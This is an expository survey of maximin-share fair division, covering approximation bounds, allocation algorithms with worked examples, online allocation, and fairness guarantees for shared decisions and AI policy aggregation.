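By the theorem, for any tolerance ε, say 1 percent, there is a number *n*_ε such that whenever at least *n*_ε people share a set of goods, some division gives each of them at least 1 − ε of her maximin share. This holds for any number of goods and any additive values. It doesn't guarantee anyone the full share, and Ezra and Garbuz built cases showing that some loss can remain at every large group size.

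It also doesn't show that any real population is large enough. Feige and Grinberg calculate a size at which their proof is certain to work. It depends on a whole number *q*, which is at least 9, and the loss is at most some constant times 1/*q*. The required number of people is at least

2^(4*q*² × (log₂ 2*q*)²)

For *q* = 9 this number has about 1,700 digits. The world's population has ten.

Lin and colleagues bound the loss for goods by a constant times ((log log *n*)/log *n*)^(1/8), which falls very slowly as *n* grows. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would improve on the 7/9 guarantee only for values of *n* with more than a million digits. For chores the exponent is 1/24, so the bound falls even more slowly.

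The proofs need groups of these sizes, but near-full shares may well become possible for everyone in much smaller groups. There is no strong evidence against that, since the loss that Ezra and Garbuz proved unavoidable is less than one part in 100 million for a million people. For a food bank with 200 member charities or a service with a billion users, 7/9 is still the best general guarantee anyone has proved, but the true figure could be much closer to 1.

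A designer can often promise more by basing the guarantee on the value of each good rather than the number of people. If people take turns picking, each of them gets at least her proportional share minus the value of her favorite good, and her proportional share is never below her maximin share. So if no good is worth more to anyone than a twentieth of her maximin share, everyone can get at least 95 percent of that share, however many people there are. This condition holds for a food bank that hands out many small loads, but not for a system that allocates a few very valuable things, like Dana's good worth 10.

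### Almost everyone, or almost the same share

Another approach is to keep the full maximin share as the benchmark and let a few people miss it. In *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, Feige and Grinberg prove that all but a constant multiple of (log *n*)² people can always get their full shares. They also show that if a system may choose whom to serve from a slightly larger pool, such as 1.01 × *n* people, it can pick *n* of them and give each nearly her full *n*-person share, provided that *n* is sufficiently large.

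Both results are flawed as personal guarantees because they guarantee nothing to the people left out. The proofs also don't let a designer choose who is left out, so it could be the people with unusual preferences, whom a floor is often meant to protect.

A lottery can spread that risk over everyone. *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) describes one that gives each person her proportional share on average and her full maximin share with a probability that approaches 1 as *n* grows. From the constants in the theorem, about 7 million people are enough for a probability of one half, and about 1.3 billion for 90 percent. The probability applies to each person separately, so in a large population some people will almost certainly receive less than their maximin share in any draw, and the theorem sets no minimum for what they receive.

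Much better lotteries exist for three people. Ezra and Garbuz cite one by Babaioff and Frosh in which each person gets her proportional share on average, at least 9/10 of her maximin share every time, and her full maximin share with probability at least 2/3.

A designer who wants to leave nobody out can lower the benchmark instead, by calculating each person's share as if there were more people. Dana would divide the goods into *d* bundles, where *d* is larger than the number of people, *n*, and the system would guarantee her goods she values at least as much as the worst bundle. For any *n*, everyone can get this share if *d* is about a third larger than *n*. Ezra and Garbuz reduced the number of extra bundles needed to a constant times √(*n* log *n*) for large groups. With their constants, each of 810,000 people can get the share she would have among 900,000. Feige and Grinberg then reduced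 the number to a constant times (log *n*)².

This is a guarantee for every person, and like a quantile share it requires only her ranking of bundles. But it can be worth nothing. If there are *n* goods worth 1 each, the maximin share is 1 with *n* bundles but 0 with *n* + 1, because one bundle is empty. It is not known whether *n* + 1 bundles are always enough for everyone to receive her share, although Schwerdtfeger proved in 2026 that five are enough for four people.

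### When full shares exist, and how hard it is to tell

Everyone can always get a full share when there are few enough goods. For three people the limit is eight goods, so Dana and the two people she shares six goods with can each get a full share, whatever the other two want. For four people the limit is ten.

Feige (2026) showed in *On MMS allocations with few items* that in a large group of *n* people, everyone can receive their full share if the goods outnumber the people by no more than about 0.93 × log₂ *n*. His proof doesn't require additive valuations, only that extra goods never make a bundle worse. Ezra and Garbuz constructed cases with 40 × log₂ *n* more goods than people, rounded up slightly, in which somebody must receive less than their full share. The largest number of goods for which full shares are guaranteed is therefore *n* + Θ(log *n*), so the number of extra goods allowed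 grows in proportion to log *n*. The limit for chores has the same form.

With so few extra goods, most people need only one. If there are *n* + *c* goods and a person's maximin share is above zero, at least *n* − *c* of the bundles in her best division contain a single good. Each of those goods would satisfy her on its own, which makes it easy to find something for almost everybody. The result suits a system that assigns roughly one thing to each person, such as a housing unit or an appointment, but not one that gives each person many.

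With more goods, full shares may or may not exist, and finding out can be very hard. *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ₂ᴾ-complete* (Gupta and Seetharaman, 2026) settled how hard, a question that had been open for more than a decade. It proves that, even for five people, the problem is as hard as any in the class Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could get an instant answer to any NP question. Such a computer could work out each person's maximin share and then check whether some division gives everyone at least their share. The paper also proves that the problem is co-NP-hard for three people, whereas for two people such a division always exists. The same results hold for chores.

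Even checking a finished division is hard. An auditor can show that the system failed Dana by producing one division in which every bundle is worth more to her than what she got, but showing that the system met its guarantee requires ruling out every such division. In complexity theory, this checking problem is classed as co-NP-complete.

These results describe the hardest inputs, and a computer can often settle a small case by exhaustive search, as Ezra and Garbuz did with eleven goods. But a designer who promises full shares may not be able to tell in advance whether the promise can be kept. Promising 7/9 of each share avoids this problem, because Huang and Zhou's algorithm always finds a suitable division in polynomial time, without first calculating anyone's maximin share.

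### Goods that overlap in value

Guarantees fall considerably when valuations are not additive, and cut and choose can fail to give even two people their maximin shares. Feige gives an example with four goods in a two-by-two grid. Both people value any nonempty bundle at 1, except that the first values a bundle at 2 if it contains a whole row, and the second if it contains a whole column. Each has a maximin share of 2. If the first person gets a row, the second gets at most the other row, which contains only one good from each column and is worth 1 to her. So at least one person always gets no more than half of their maximin share.

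Researchers distinguish several kinds of overlap. A valuation is *submodular* if a good adds less value the more a person already has, as when a second umbrella is worth less than the first. It is *fractionally subadditive*, or XOS, if the value of a bundle is the highest of several additive scores, as when a person has several possible projects and uses her goods for the one they suit best. It is *subadditive* if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. Every submodular valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive.

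Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations*, have the best guarantees for the two broader classes.

| Valuations | Everyone can always get | Not always more than |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 | 20/21 |
| Submodular | 10/27, about 0.37 | 3/4 |
| XOS | 5/16, about 0.31 | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/(8(1 + log\* *n*)) | 1/2 |

In the last row, log\* *n* is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from *n*, before the result is 1 or less. For 65,536 it is 4, since the successive results are 16, 4, 2 and 1. The guarantee approaches zero as *n* grows, and it is not known whether some fixed fraction is always possible. But log\* *n* is at most 5 for any population that could exist, and Li and Sun's more exact formula gives 1/30 for every group from 17 people up to 2^65,536. This guarantee is weak, but it applies to populations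 of ordinary size, unlike the near-full shares, which require sufficiently large groups.

Goods that are useful only in combination, such as consecutive machine slots for Ana, fall outside all of these classes. We can adapt Feige's grid so that a bundle is worthless to the first person unless it contains a whole row, and worthless to the second unless it contains a whole column. Each person can divide the goods into two bundles that are useful to them, so both have maximin shares above zero. But any division leaves at least one of them with nothing of value, so for such goods, no fraction of the maximin share above zero can be guaranteed to everyone, even with two people.

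## How allocation algorithms secure each person's share

The 7/9 guarantee comes from an algorithm that builds bundles one at a time and gives each to someone who values it highly enough. A simpler algorithm of the same kind guarantees everyone at least half of their maximin share, and its proof is short enough to give in full.

### A guarantee of one half

The algorithm starts by replacing the real goods with imaginary ones that everyone ranks in the same order. Each person values the first imaginary good as much as her favorite real good, the second as much as her second favorite, and so on. Nobody's maximin share changes, because it depends only on the values a person assigns, not on which goods have those values. Barman and Krishnamurthy (2017) explain in *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* that a common ranking is the hardest case, since everyone competes for the same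 goods.

After dividing the list, the algorithm assigns the real goods. It goes down the list from the top, and whoever received the good at position *j* picks her favorite of the real goods that remain. At most *j* − 1 goods have been taken by then, so at least one of her *j* favorites is left, and her pick is worth at least as much to her as the good on the list.

The algorithm can leave out anyone whose maximin share is zero, since she needs nothing to reach it. It then divides each remaining person's values by her maximin share, so that every share becomes 1.

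Next, the algorithm looks for a good that is worth at least 1/2 to somebody, gives it to her, and removes both the good and the person, repeating this until no such good remains. This never hurts the people still waiting. If *n* people are present, each of them can divide the goods into *n* bundles worth at least 1 to her. Removing one good lowers the value of at most one bundle, and she can add what is left of that bundle to the others. She then has *n* − 1 bundles worth at least 1 each, one for every person still waiting.

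Suppose *k* people are waiting and each remaining good is worth less than 1/2 to every one of them. The remaining goods together are worth at least *k* to each person. The algorithm puts goods into an empty bag one at a time until the bag is worth at least 1/2 to somebody, then gives that person the bag. To anyone else still waiting, the bag was worth less than 1/2 before the last good went in, and that good is worth less than 1/2, so the full bag is worth less than 1.

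Each bag therefore reduces the value of the remaining goods by less than 1 for everyone still waiting. After *j* people have left with bags, the remaining goods are worth at least *k* − *j* to each person still waiting. While anyone is waiting, *j* is at most *k* − 1, so the remaining goods are worth at least 1 to that person, which is enough to fill another bag. The algorithm can continue until everyone has at least 1/2, then give any leftover goods to anyone.

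This proof doesn't use the common ranking, but the proofs of the stronger guarantees do. *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (Garg and Taki, 2019) describes a more general version of the last step. If no good is worth more than α to anyone, filling bags gives everyone at least 1 − α.

### A run with three people

Suppose Eva, Femi and Gita share eight goods.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Maximin share |
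|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Femi | 8 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Gita | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Each person can divide the goods into three bundles that she values equally. Femi, for example, can make the bundles {B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, each worth 20 to her. The algorithm sorts each person's values and divides them by her share, which gives this list.

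| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Femi | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gita | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All three would accept position 1 on its own. Suppose Eva gets it and leaves. No other good is worth 0.5 to Femi or Gita, so the algorithm starts a bag. Position 2 brings the bag's value to 0.4 for both of them, and position 3 brings it to 0.8. Suppose Femi takes the bag. The remaining goods are worth 1.6 to Gita, and she accepts the next bag, which contains positions 4 and 5 and is worth 0.8 to her.

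The algorithm now converts positions into real goods. Eva picks A. Femi picks B and then E, which ties with G. Gita picks H and then C, which ties with D and G. Eva now has 7 against a share of 10, Femi has 22 against 20, and Gita has 10 against 10. Femi and Gita do better than the list guaranteed because nobody else had taken their favorites. D, F and G remain, and giving D to Eva brings her to 11, so everyone has at least a full share.

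### From one half to seven ninths

The proof fails if we raise the target to 3/4. A good that nobody accepts on its own could then be worth almost 3/4, so a bag could be worth almost 3/2 to someone who doesn't get it, and the goods could run out before she gets a bag. To prevent this, the stronger algorithms give away more of the valuable goods before they start filling bags.

Garg and Taki do this with small sets of goods. When *n* people are waiting, their algorithm offers the goods at positions *n* and *n* + 1 as a pair. Each person waiting has a division into *n* bundles, so at least two of the top *n* + 1 goods are in the same bundle. She can swap those two for the goods at positions *n* and *n* + 1, which are worth no more to her, so no other bundle loses value. Removing the pair then affects only the bundle that contains it. The same argument works for three goods at positions 2*n*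 − 1, 2*n* and 2*n* + 1. If nobody accepts those three at a target of 3/4, every good from position 2*n* + 1 onward is worth less than 1/4 to everyone waiting. The algorithm then starts each bag with two of the top 2*n* goods, pairing the most valuable with the least valuable, the second most valuable with the second least, and so on, and fills the bag with small goods.

To reach 10/13, Heidari and colleagues also give away some pairs of goods that can hurt the people still waiting. If a pair is worth at most 1 to someone, losing it doesn't lower her maximin share. At worst its goods come from two of her bundles, and she can merge what remains into one bundle worth at least 1. If the pair is worth more than 1 to her, her maximin share may fall. To limit this loss, the algorithm pairs the top good with the lowest-ranked good that still makes the pair acceptable to somebody. If that pair is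 worth more than 1 to her, replacing the lower good with the next one down would make it worth less than 10/13. Her values therefore drop by more than 3/13 between those two neighboring goods, and the proof uses this gap to make up for part of her loss.

Their algorithm also treats these early bundles as provisional. Once it has given away all the bundles it can, it sorts people into two groups by how much they value a particular good further down the list, and picks one group to favor. It then reassigns the early bundles so that as many as possible go to the favored group, giving each bundle only to someone who finds it acceptable. Anyone in the favored group who still has no bundle then values each bundle that went to the other group at less than 10/13.

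The algorithm also changes the starting bags. In one of the two cases, it combines the goods at positions *k* and *n* + *k*, so that everyone agrees on the ranking of the starting bags. In the other, it starts each bag with three goods.

Huang and Zhou reached 7/9 by tracking which bundles each waiting person could still form. For each person, the proof keeps an imaginary division of goods, which begins as the division that gives her maximin share. Whenever somebody else leaves with a real bundle, the proof deletes corresponding goods from the imaginary division and rearranges the rest into one bundle fewer. Each imaginary good corresponds to a different real good that is worth at least as much to her. Some imaginary bundles may fall below 1, but exchanging large and small goods between bundles limits the shortfalls.

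In the example with three people and 17 goods, the first bundle given out is worth 55/54 to one of the people still waiting. Her two imaginary bundles are then worth 1 and 53/54. She receives goods worth 44/54, slightly more than the guaranteed 42/54.

The algorithm avoids calculating maximin shares by first assuming that each person's share equals her proportional share, which is never lower than her real share. If a run leaves some people without a bundle, their assumed shares must have been too high. The algorithm lowers each such person's assumed share to the highest level at which a bundle she rejected would have satisfied her, then starts again. The assumed shares never fall below the real ones, so a successful run gives everyone at least 7/9 of her real share. GPT-6.1 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed this search. For *n* people and *m* goods, the proven limit on its running time grows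 with *n*⁷*m*⁵, which is 10¹⁷ for ten people and 100 goods, although typical cases may need far fewer steps.

This algorithm can't guarantee more than 7/9 of each person's full share. Suppose three people all value two goods at 7/9 each, three goods at 1/3 each, and a large number of tiny goods at 4/9 in total. The algorithm gives two of them just one good each, worth 7/9, although all three could have received a full share.

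### A linear program for large populations

The November 2026 algorithm of Lin and colleagues gives everyone almost a full share in sufficiently large populations. It handles everyone at once and first lists candidate bundles for each person, each worth nearly 1 to her. These include the *n* bundles of a division that achieves her maximin share, versions of those bundles with some small goods removed, and short runs of consecutive goods.

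A linear program, which optimizes a quantity subject to linear constraints, then assigns each person fractions of her candidate bundles that add up to one. If *x*(*i*, *S*) is the fraction of bundle *S* that goes to person *i*, the program makes *λ* as small as possible while requiring, for every position *j* on the list, that

Σ *x*(*i*, *S*) × (number of goods in *S* among the first *j*) ≤ *λ* × *j*

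where the sum covers all people and all their candidate bundles. It is enough to limit total demand for the first *j* goods because everyone ranks the goods alike, so any good at or above position *j* can replace the one at *j*. Giving each person a fraction 1/*n* of every bundle in her own division always achieves *λ* = 1.

If *λ* is well below 1, the plan leaves valuable goods unused all along the list. The algorithm can then turn the fractions into whole bundles, one each for all but a constant multiple of (log *n*)² people. The unused goods are worth at least *n*(1 − *λ*) to each person who still has nothing, and the algorithm serves these people by filling bags. The constants in the proof are so large that, for it to cover a million people, the plan would have to leave more than 60 percent of the goods unused.

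If *λ* is close to 1, the algorithm looks for similar people instead. The linear program's dual, a companion program, sets a price for each good. These prices show that nearly everyone depends on the same valuable goods at the top of the list, with only a few of them in each bundle, and that all the other goods together are worth little to them. The algorithm rounds values down slightly and groups people whose rounded values match at selected positions, so that one person's division can supply bundles for her whole group. It uses the less valuable goods to complete some bundles and to serve the few people who don't fit this pattern.

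Feige and Grinberg also group people, but their algorithm exchanges parts of one division for parts of another. Suppose one person's division contains a bundle of two apples and a bundle of two pears, and another person's contains two bundles of one apple and one pear each. Both pairs of bundles use the same goods, so the algorithm can replace one pair with the other and leave the rest of the division unchanged. They prove that if there are few types of goods and each bundle is small, any two people's divisions can be split into small matching blocks that use the same goods. The algorithm starts with a division that suits the largest group and converts blocks of it for everyone else.

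### Where the method breaks

These proofs assume that a bundle's value to a person is the sum of the values of its goods. That assumption fails if Gita needs both a left shoe and a right shoe, and neither is worth anything to her without the other. She would turn down a bag containing only one of them, but if someone else takes that bag, she loses the whole value of the pair. For submodular valuations, Barman and Krishnamurthy had people take turns picking goods, and could prove only that each person gets at least a tenth of their maximin share. Other methods have since raised that guarantee to 10/27.

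The algorithms also need correct values. They test each bag against the values recorded for a person, so if those are wrong, she can receive a bundle that meets the guarantee by the recorded values but not by her true ones. And they need the full list of goods before they give any away, because a maximin share depends on all of them.

### Goods that arrive over time

A food bank often has to give away one donation before it knows what the next will be. Suppose two charities agree on what each load is worth, and two loads worth 1 each arrive in the morning. If the food bank gives both loads to one charity and nothing else arrives, the other charity gets nothing, although its maximin share is 1. If it gives one load to each and a load worth 2 arrives in the afternoon, both maximin shares rise to 2, but one charity ends the day with only 1. So no fixed rule can guarantee each charity more than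 half of its maximin share.

Guarantees are harder to make when goods arrive one at a time. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) proves that without information about future goods, no algorithm can guarantee even two people any positive fraction of their maximin shares. It also rules out a much weaker guarantee, that each person gets a given fraction of her proportional share after counting one good she didn't receive. The proof assumes an adversary who chooses each new good after seeing who got the earlier ones. Real donors don't behave like this, so an algorithm may still do well in practice, but it can't offer a guarantee without further assumptions.

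*Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice* (Berlin, Eden and Feldman, 2026) studies what changes if the system knows each person's maximin share in advance, perhaps from past donations. In the example, a food bank that knew both shares were 2 would know to give both morning loads to one charity and save the afternoon load for the other. The paper also compares this with other kinds of advance information.

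| What the system knows about each person in advance | Fraction of the maximin share it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| The value of her most valuable good | None |
| The total value of all the goods | 1/2 for two people, none for three or more |
| Her maximin share | About 1/*H*ₙ for large *n* |
| All the values that will occur, but not their order | At least 7/9 |

Here *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which grows slowly with the number of people. For 200 charities, Berlin and colleagues can guarantee at least 14 percent of each share, and no algorithm that knows only the shares can guarantee more than 17 percent. Their algorithm sets a target for everyone and ranks people by priority. Each new good goes to the highest-ranked person it would bring to her target. If it would bring nobody to their target, it goes to the person with the highest weighted value for it, and people with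 low priority have larger weights to compensate.

Collecting goods into batches helps a great deal. With two batches, a system that knows each person's share can guarantee everyone 4/7 of it, however many people there are. If the system has only estimates of the shares, each accurate to within a factor η, a guarantee of α falls to αη². This is because the system has to multiply each estimate by η in case it is too high, and the estimate may already have been too low by the same factor. With η = 0.9, 4/7 drops to about 0.46.

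In other systems, the goods are known but people arrive over time, and the system must allocate goods to each person on arrival. Zhou (2026), in *An Order-Optimal Square-Root Bound for Online Maximin Share Allocation with Known Types*, gives an example with four goods and two people. The first to arrive values each good at 1, so her maximin share is 2. If she gets two goods, the next person may want only those two and receive nothing of value. Giving her one good protects the next person but leaves her with half her share.

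The system in this example knows that each person will have one of seven possible valuations, but not which one. Zhou proves that the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k* as the number of possible valuations, *k*, grows. An earlier algorithm guaranteed 1/*k*, and Zhou's general algorithm improves on it only when *k* is at least 457.

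## Guarantees when one decision applies to everyone

Most choices about how an AI system behaves, such as a language model's default tone or its rule for refusing requests, apply to every user at once. Because these choices can't be divided into bundles and handed out, a designer who wants to promise each person a share has to redefine what a share is.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) does this for systems that make several decisions. The model has *m* issues, and the system must choose exactly one alternative on each. Each person has a utility of zero or more for every alternative, and her utility for the outcome is the sum over all issues. Dividing goods is a special case, with one issue per good and one alternative per possible recipient. In general, though, a single alternative can please many people.

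A person's proportional share is 1/*n* of what she would get if she decided every issue herself:

(1/*n*) × Σ (her highest utility on issue *t*)

where the sum runs over all *m* issues.

### Six settings and three people

Suppose Hugo, Iris and Kemi share a home assistant with six yes/no settings. Hugo and Iris agree on all six, and Kemi wants the opposite on each. Each person gets 1 point for every setting that goes their way, so each person's proportional share is 6/3 = 2 points.

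| Rule | Hugo | Iris | Kemi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each setting | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Highest total with a floor at the proportional share | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Leximin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Majority voting also gives the highest total utility here, because each setting that goes to Kemi lowers the utility of the other two by 1 each and raises hers by only 1. The floor gives her two settings. Maximizing the product of utilities happens to give the same result, since 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 is more than 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 or 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Leximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. It splits the settings equally between Kemi and the other two, even though they outnumber her.

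The floor depends on having several settings to trade, and links between settings can prevent some trades. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) studies cases in which constraints rule out the outcomes that would otherwise count as fair. This would happen if two of Kemi's settings could not both be on.

### Weaker shares

Since no system can always deliver the proportional share, Conitzer and colleagues propose weaker benchmarks, which differ when some issues matter more than others. Suppose Kemi values getting her way on the six settings at 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the same values Dana gave her six goods.

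| Benchmark | What Kemi would get if | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | she received a third of her highest possible total | 8 |
| Maximin share | she divided the settings into three bundles and decided only those in the bundle worth least to her | 7 |
| Round robin share | people took turns deciding one setting each, she went last, and she got nothing from the others' choices | 5 |
| Pessimistic proportional share | she decided a third of the settings, but an adversary chose which | 4 |

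Kemi's round robin share is 5. Two other people choose before each of her turns, so at worst she gets her third most important setting on her first turn and her sixth on her second, which are worth 3 and 2. In general, a person gets *p* = ⌊*m*/*n*⌋ turns, where the brackets mean rounding down, and her share is the sum of her *n*th, 2*n*th, …, *pn*th highest values.

*Proportionality up to one issue* requires that each person would reach her proportional share if the system switched one issue to her favorite alternative. It doesn't guarantee her any minimum outcome. Kemi could lose all six settings and the requirement would still be met, because switching the setting worth 10 would take her past her proportional share of 8.

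### Which rules deliver them

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The table lists what Conitzer and colleagues proved about Pareto optimality and their three new benchmarks.

| Rule | Round robin share | Pessimistic proportional share | Proportional share up to one issue | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Full | Full | Full | No |
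| Leximin | Full | Full | At least half | Yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare | At least 1/*n* | At least 1/*n* | Full | Yes |
| Maximum Nash welfare, dividing goods | Just over half | Full | Full | Yes |

Round robin can miss good compromises. Suppose two people face two issues, and each person has a favorite alternative on a different issue, worth 1 to her and 0 to the other person. Each issue also has a compromise worth 2/3 to both. Round robin gives each person a total of 1, whereas choosing the compromise on both issues would give each 4/3.

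Leximin avoids this, but it guarantees everyone their round robin share only if the designer first rescales each person's utilities so that their share equals 1. Taking turns would then give everyone at least 1, so the outcome with the highest minimum utility must also give everyone at least 1.

Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, protects individuals much less well when one decision applies to everyone than when a system divides goods. Suppose 100 people face 100 issues, and Kemi gets 1 from each issue that goes her way and 0.0006 from each that doesn't. Each of the other 99 people has an issue of their own, worth 1 to them if Kemi loses it. They also each get 0.031 if Kemi loses the one remaining issue. Deciding that issue for Kemi raises her utility from 0.06 to about 1.06, which multiplies the product by nearly 18. Deciding it against her raises each of the others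 from 1 to 1.031, which multiplies the product by more than 20. Maximizing the product therefore means deciding every issue against Kemi, which leaves her with 0.06, although her pessimistic proportional share is 1. When a system divides goods, each good goes to one person, so denying it to Kemi can't give many others a small gain each.

For shared decisions, finding a Pareto optimal outcome that gives everyone even the pessimistic proportional share is NP-hard, though a fast algorithm can do this when dividing goods. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether there is always a Pareto optimal outcome that gives everyone the full round robin share and is proportional up to one issue.

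### Decisions that can hurt

All these benchmarks measure utility from zero, but a shared decision can leave people worse off than they were. Suppose two people disagree on three issues, and each gets 0 from an issue that goes her way and −100 from one that doesn't. One of them must lose at least two issues and end up with −200 or worse. Her highest possible total is 0, so her proportional share is also 0. Switching one issue in her favor would raise her total to −100 at most, so no outcome satisfies even proportionality up to one issue.

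Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities*, solve this by counting up from each person's worst outcome. Their *general fair share* is

worst total + (1/*n*) × (best total − worst total)

In the example, this share is −300 + 300/2 = −150. The person with −200 would get −100 if the decision on one issue changed, so the outcome meets the share up to one issue. Aziz and colleagues prove that a version of round robin always meets it up to one issue. On each turn, a person decides the issue with the largest gap between her best and worst alternatives. Like normalized satisfaction, this guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's zero point, but the "up to one issue" qualification weakens it as much as before.

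### A hundred people and ten issues

These benchmarks work best when there are at least as many issues as people. With 100 people and ten issues, *p* is zero, so the round robin share and the pessimistic proportional share are zero for everyone. The maximin share is also zero, since at least 90 of the 100 bundles are empty. Proportionality up to one issue holds for every possible outcome, because a person's most important issue is worth at least a hundredth of the total. A system serving millions of people could meet all four guarantees while completely ignoring any one person's preferences.

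The proportional share is still positive, but it may be impossible to give everyone that much. If each issue has 100 alternatives and each alternative pleases a different person, ten decisions can please at most ten people.

Guarantees are easier to give on yes/no issues. Ten such issues have 1,024 combinations of answers, and only one of these gives a person who cares about every issue nothing they want. A hundred people therefore rule out at most 100 combinations, and any of the others gives everyone at least one answer they want. The benchmarks above don't reflect this because they are based on how many issues each person could decide alone. Counting the outcomes each person would reject gives a guarantee that still holds in larger groups, and both the quantile guarantee and the proportional veto core use this approach.

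### Lotteries

If the system may choose at random, maximizing Nash welfare gives everyone at least their full proportional share in expectation. Conitzer and colleagues show this by replacing each issue with *K* copies, each worth 1/*K* as much. The rule still guarantees proportionality up to one issue, so anyone's shortfall is at most the value of one copy, which approaches zero as *K* grows. The fraction of copies decided a given way becomes the probability of deciding the original issue that way.

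*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) divides the probability of choosing each option equally among the *n* people affected, and each person's 1/*n* share must go to her favorite option. If two people want A and a third wants B, the system must choose A two thirds of the time. This has the same effect as a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and decides as she would. Nobody has a reason to lie about her favorite, and everyone gets at least 1/*n* of her highest possible expected utility.

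The rule excludes compromises, which can leave everyone worse off. If two people want opposite extremes, each worth 1 to the person who wants it and 0 to the other, each person expects 1/2, even when a compromise would guarantee both of them 2/3. Caiata and colleagues accept this because they think having a say matters in itself. In their example, one of two children in a car always gets the second-best seat while the other alternates between the best and the worst. The first child may be just as happy overall but never gets to sit in front. That seems a reasonable complaint, but it is less convincing in a case like medical triage, where most people probably care more about the result than about whose favorite rule the system used.

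Designers can also set the minimum directly. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) maximizes total welfare subject to a minimum reward for each person, partly because Nash welfare does not let users set their own requirements.

Lotteries can guarantee each person more than zero, but only on average, and the guaranteed share, 1/*n* for a group of *n* people, shrinks as the group grows. With a billion users, each person is guaranteed a billionth of what they could have had.

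### A rank among all policies

Quantile guarantees also hold for shared decisions. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) proves that, for any number of people, there is always an AI policy that each person likes at least as much as 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of all policies.

A *policy* states how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, or state. Everyone faces the same states and actions, but each person *i* has her own reward *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in state *s*. Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by *x*(*s*, *a*), the fraction of the time that the system is in state *s* and takes action *a*. These fractions are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A person's utility for a policy is

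*u*ᵢ(*x*) = Σ *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) × *x*(*s*, *a*)

Because this formula is linear, all the policies she likes equally lie on a flat slice through the polytope, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Her quantile for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume on the worse side of its slice. Changing the unit or zero point of her utilities doesn't move the slice.

If the policy at the polytope's centroid (its balance point) is chosen, at least 1/*e* of all policies, by volume, are no better for any given person. This follows from a theorem Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960. Any flat cut through the centroid of a *d*-dimensional convex solid leaves at least (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d* of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 for a triangle and falls toward 1/*e* as *d* grows. For each person, the policies exactly as good for her as the centroid policy form such a cut. The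 bound applies to each person separately, so adding more people doesn't weaken it.

In general, no fraction higher than 1/*e* can be guaranteed to everyone. Suppose a routing system divides trucks among three roads, and one person who hates trucks lives on each. The possible splits form a triangle. With an even split, each resident is at least as well off as under any split that sends a third or more of the trucks down her road. Those splits make up (2/3)² = 4/9 of the triangle, so her quantile is 4/9. Any other split sends more than a third down somebody's road, which lowers that person's quantile. With ten roads, the highest quantile that can be guaranteed to every resident is 0.9⁹, about 39 percent, and it approaches 1/*e* as the number of roads increases.

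The proof in *Policy Aggregation* uses an example in which each person wants one particular action, and that example doesn't establish the limit. If the residents were shopkeepers who each wanted the trucks on their own road, an even split among many roads would put each of them at about the 63rd percentile. The proof works if each person instead wants to avoid one particular action.

The result for policies is firmer than the one for goods, which depends on an unproved version of the Erdős matching conjecture. Policies do not need the conjecture because they can mix actions in any proportion. Chi, Sun and Wang (2026), in *A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings*, proved the original conjecture for sets of any fixed size when the number of disjoint sets is large enough. In fair division, this corresponds to small bundles and many people. For goods, Babichenko and colleagues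 need the opposite case, in which the number of people is fixed and the bundles grow without limit.

### What a rank leaves out

A policy can rank well for someone and still give them very little utility. With 100 roads and 100 shopkeepers, an even split gives each shopkeeper only 1 percent of the trucks, yet each prefers it to 63 percent of all policies, because most policies give any particular shopkeeper even less. A guarantee about rank therefore doesn't protect a shopkeeper who needs a certain number of customers to stay in business.

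The centroid also doesn't depend on people's preferences, so it stays the same even if everyone has the same favorite policy. Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the highest quantile that everyone can reach in the case at hand. Their *max-quantile* algorithm tries a value *q*, calculates the utility each person needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether some policy gives everyone at least that much. It raises *q* if such a policy exists and lowers it otherwise. Among the policies that reach the best *q*, it picks the one with the highest total utility.

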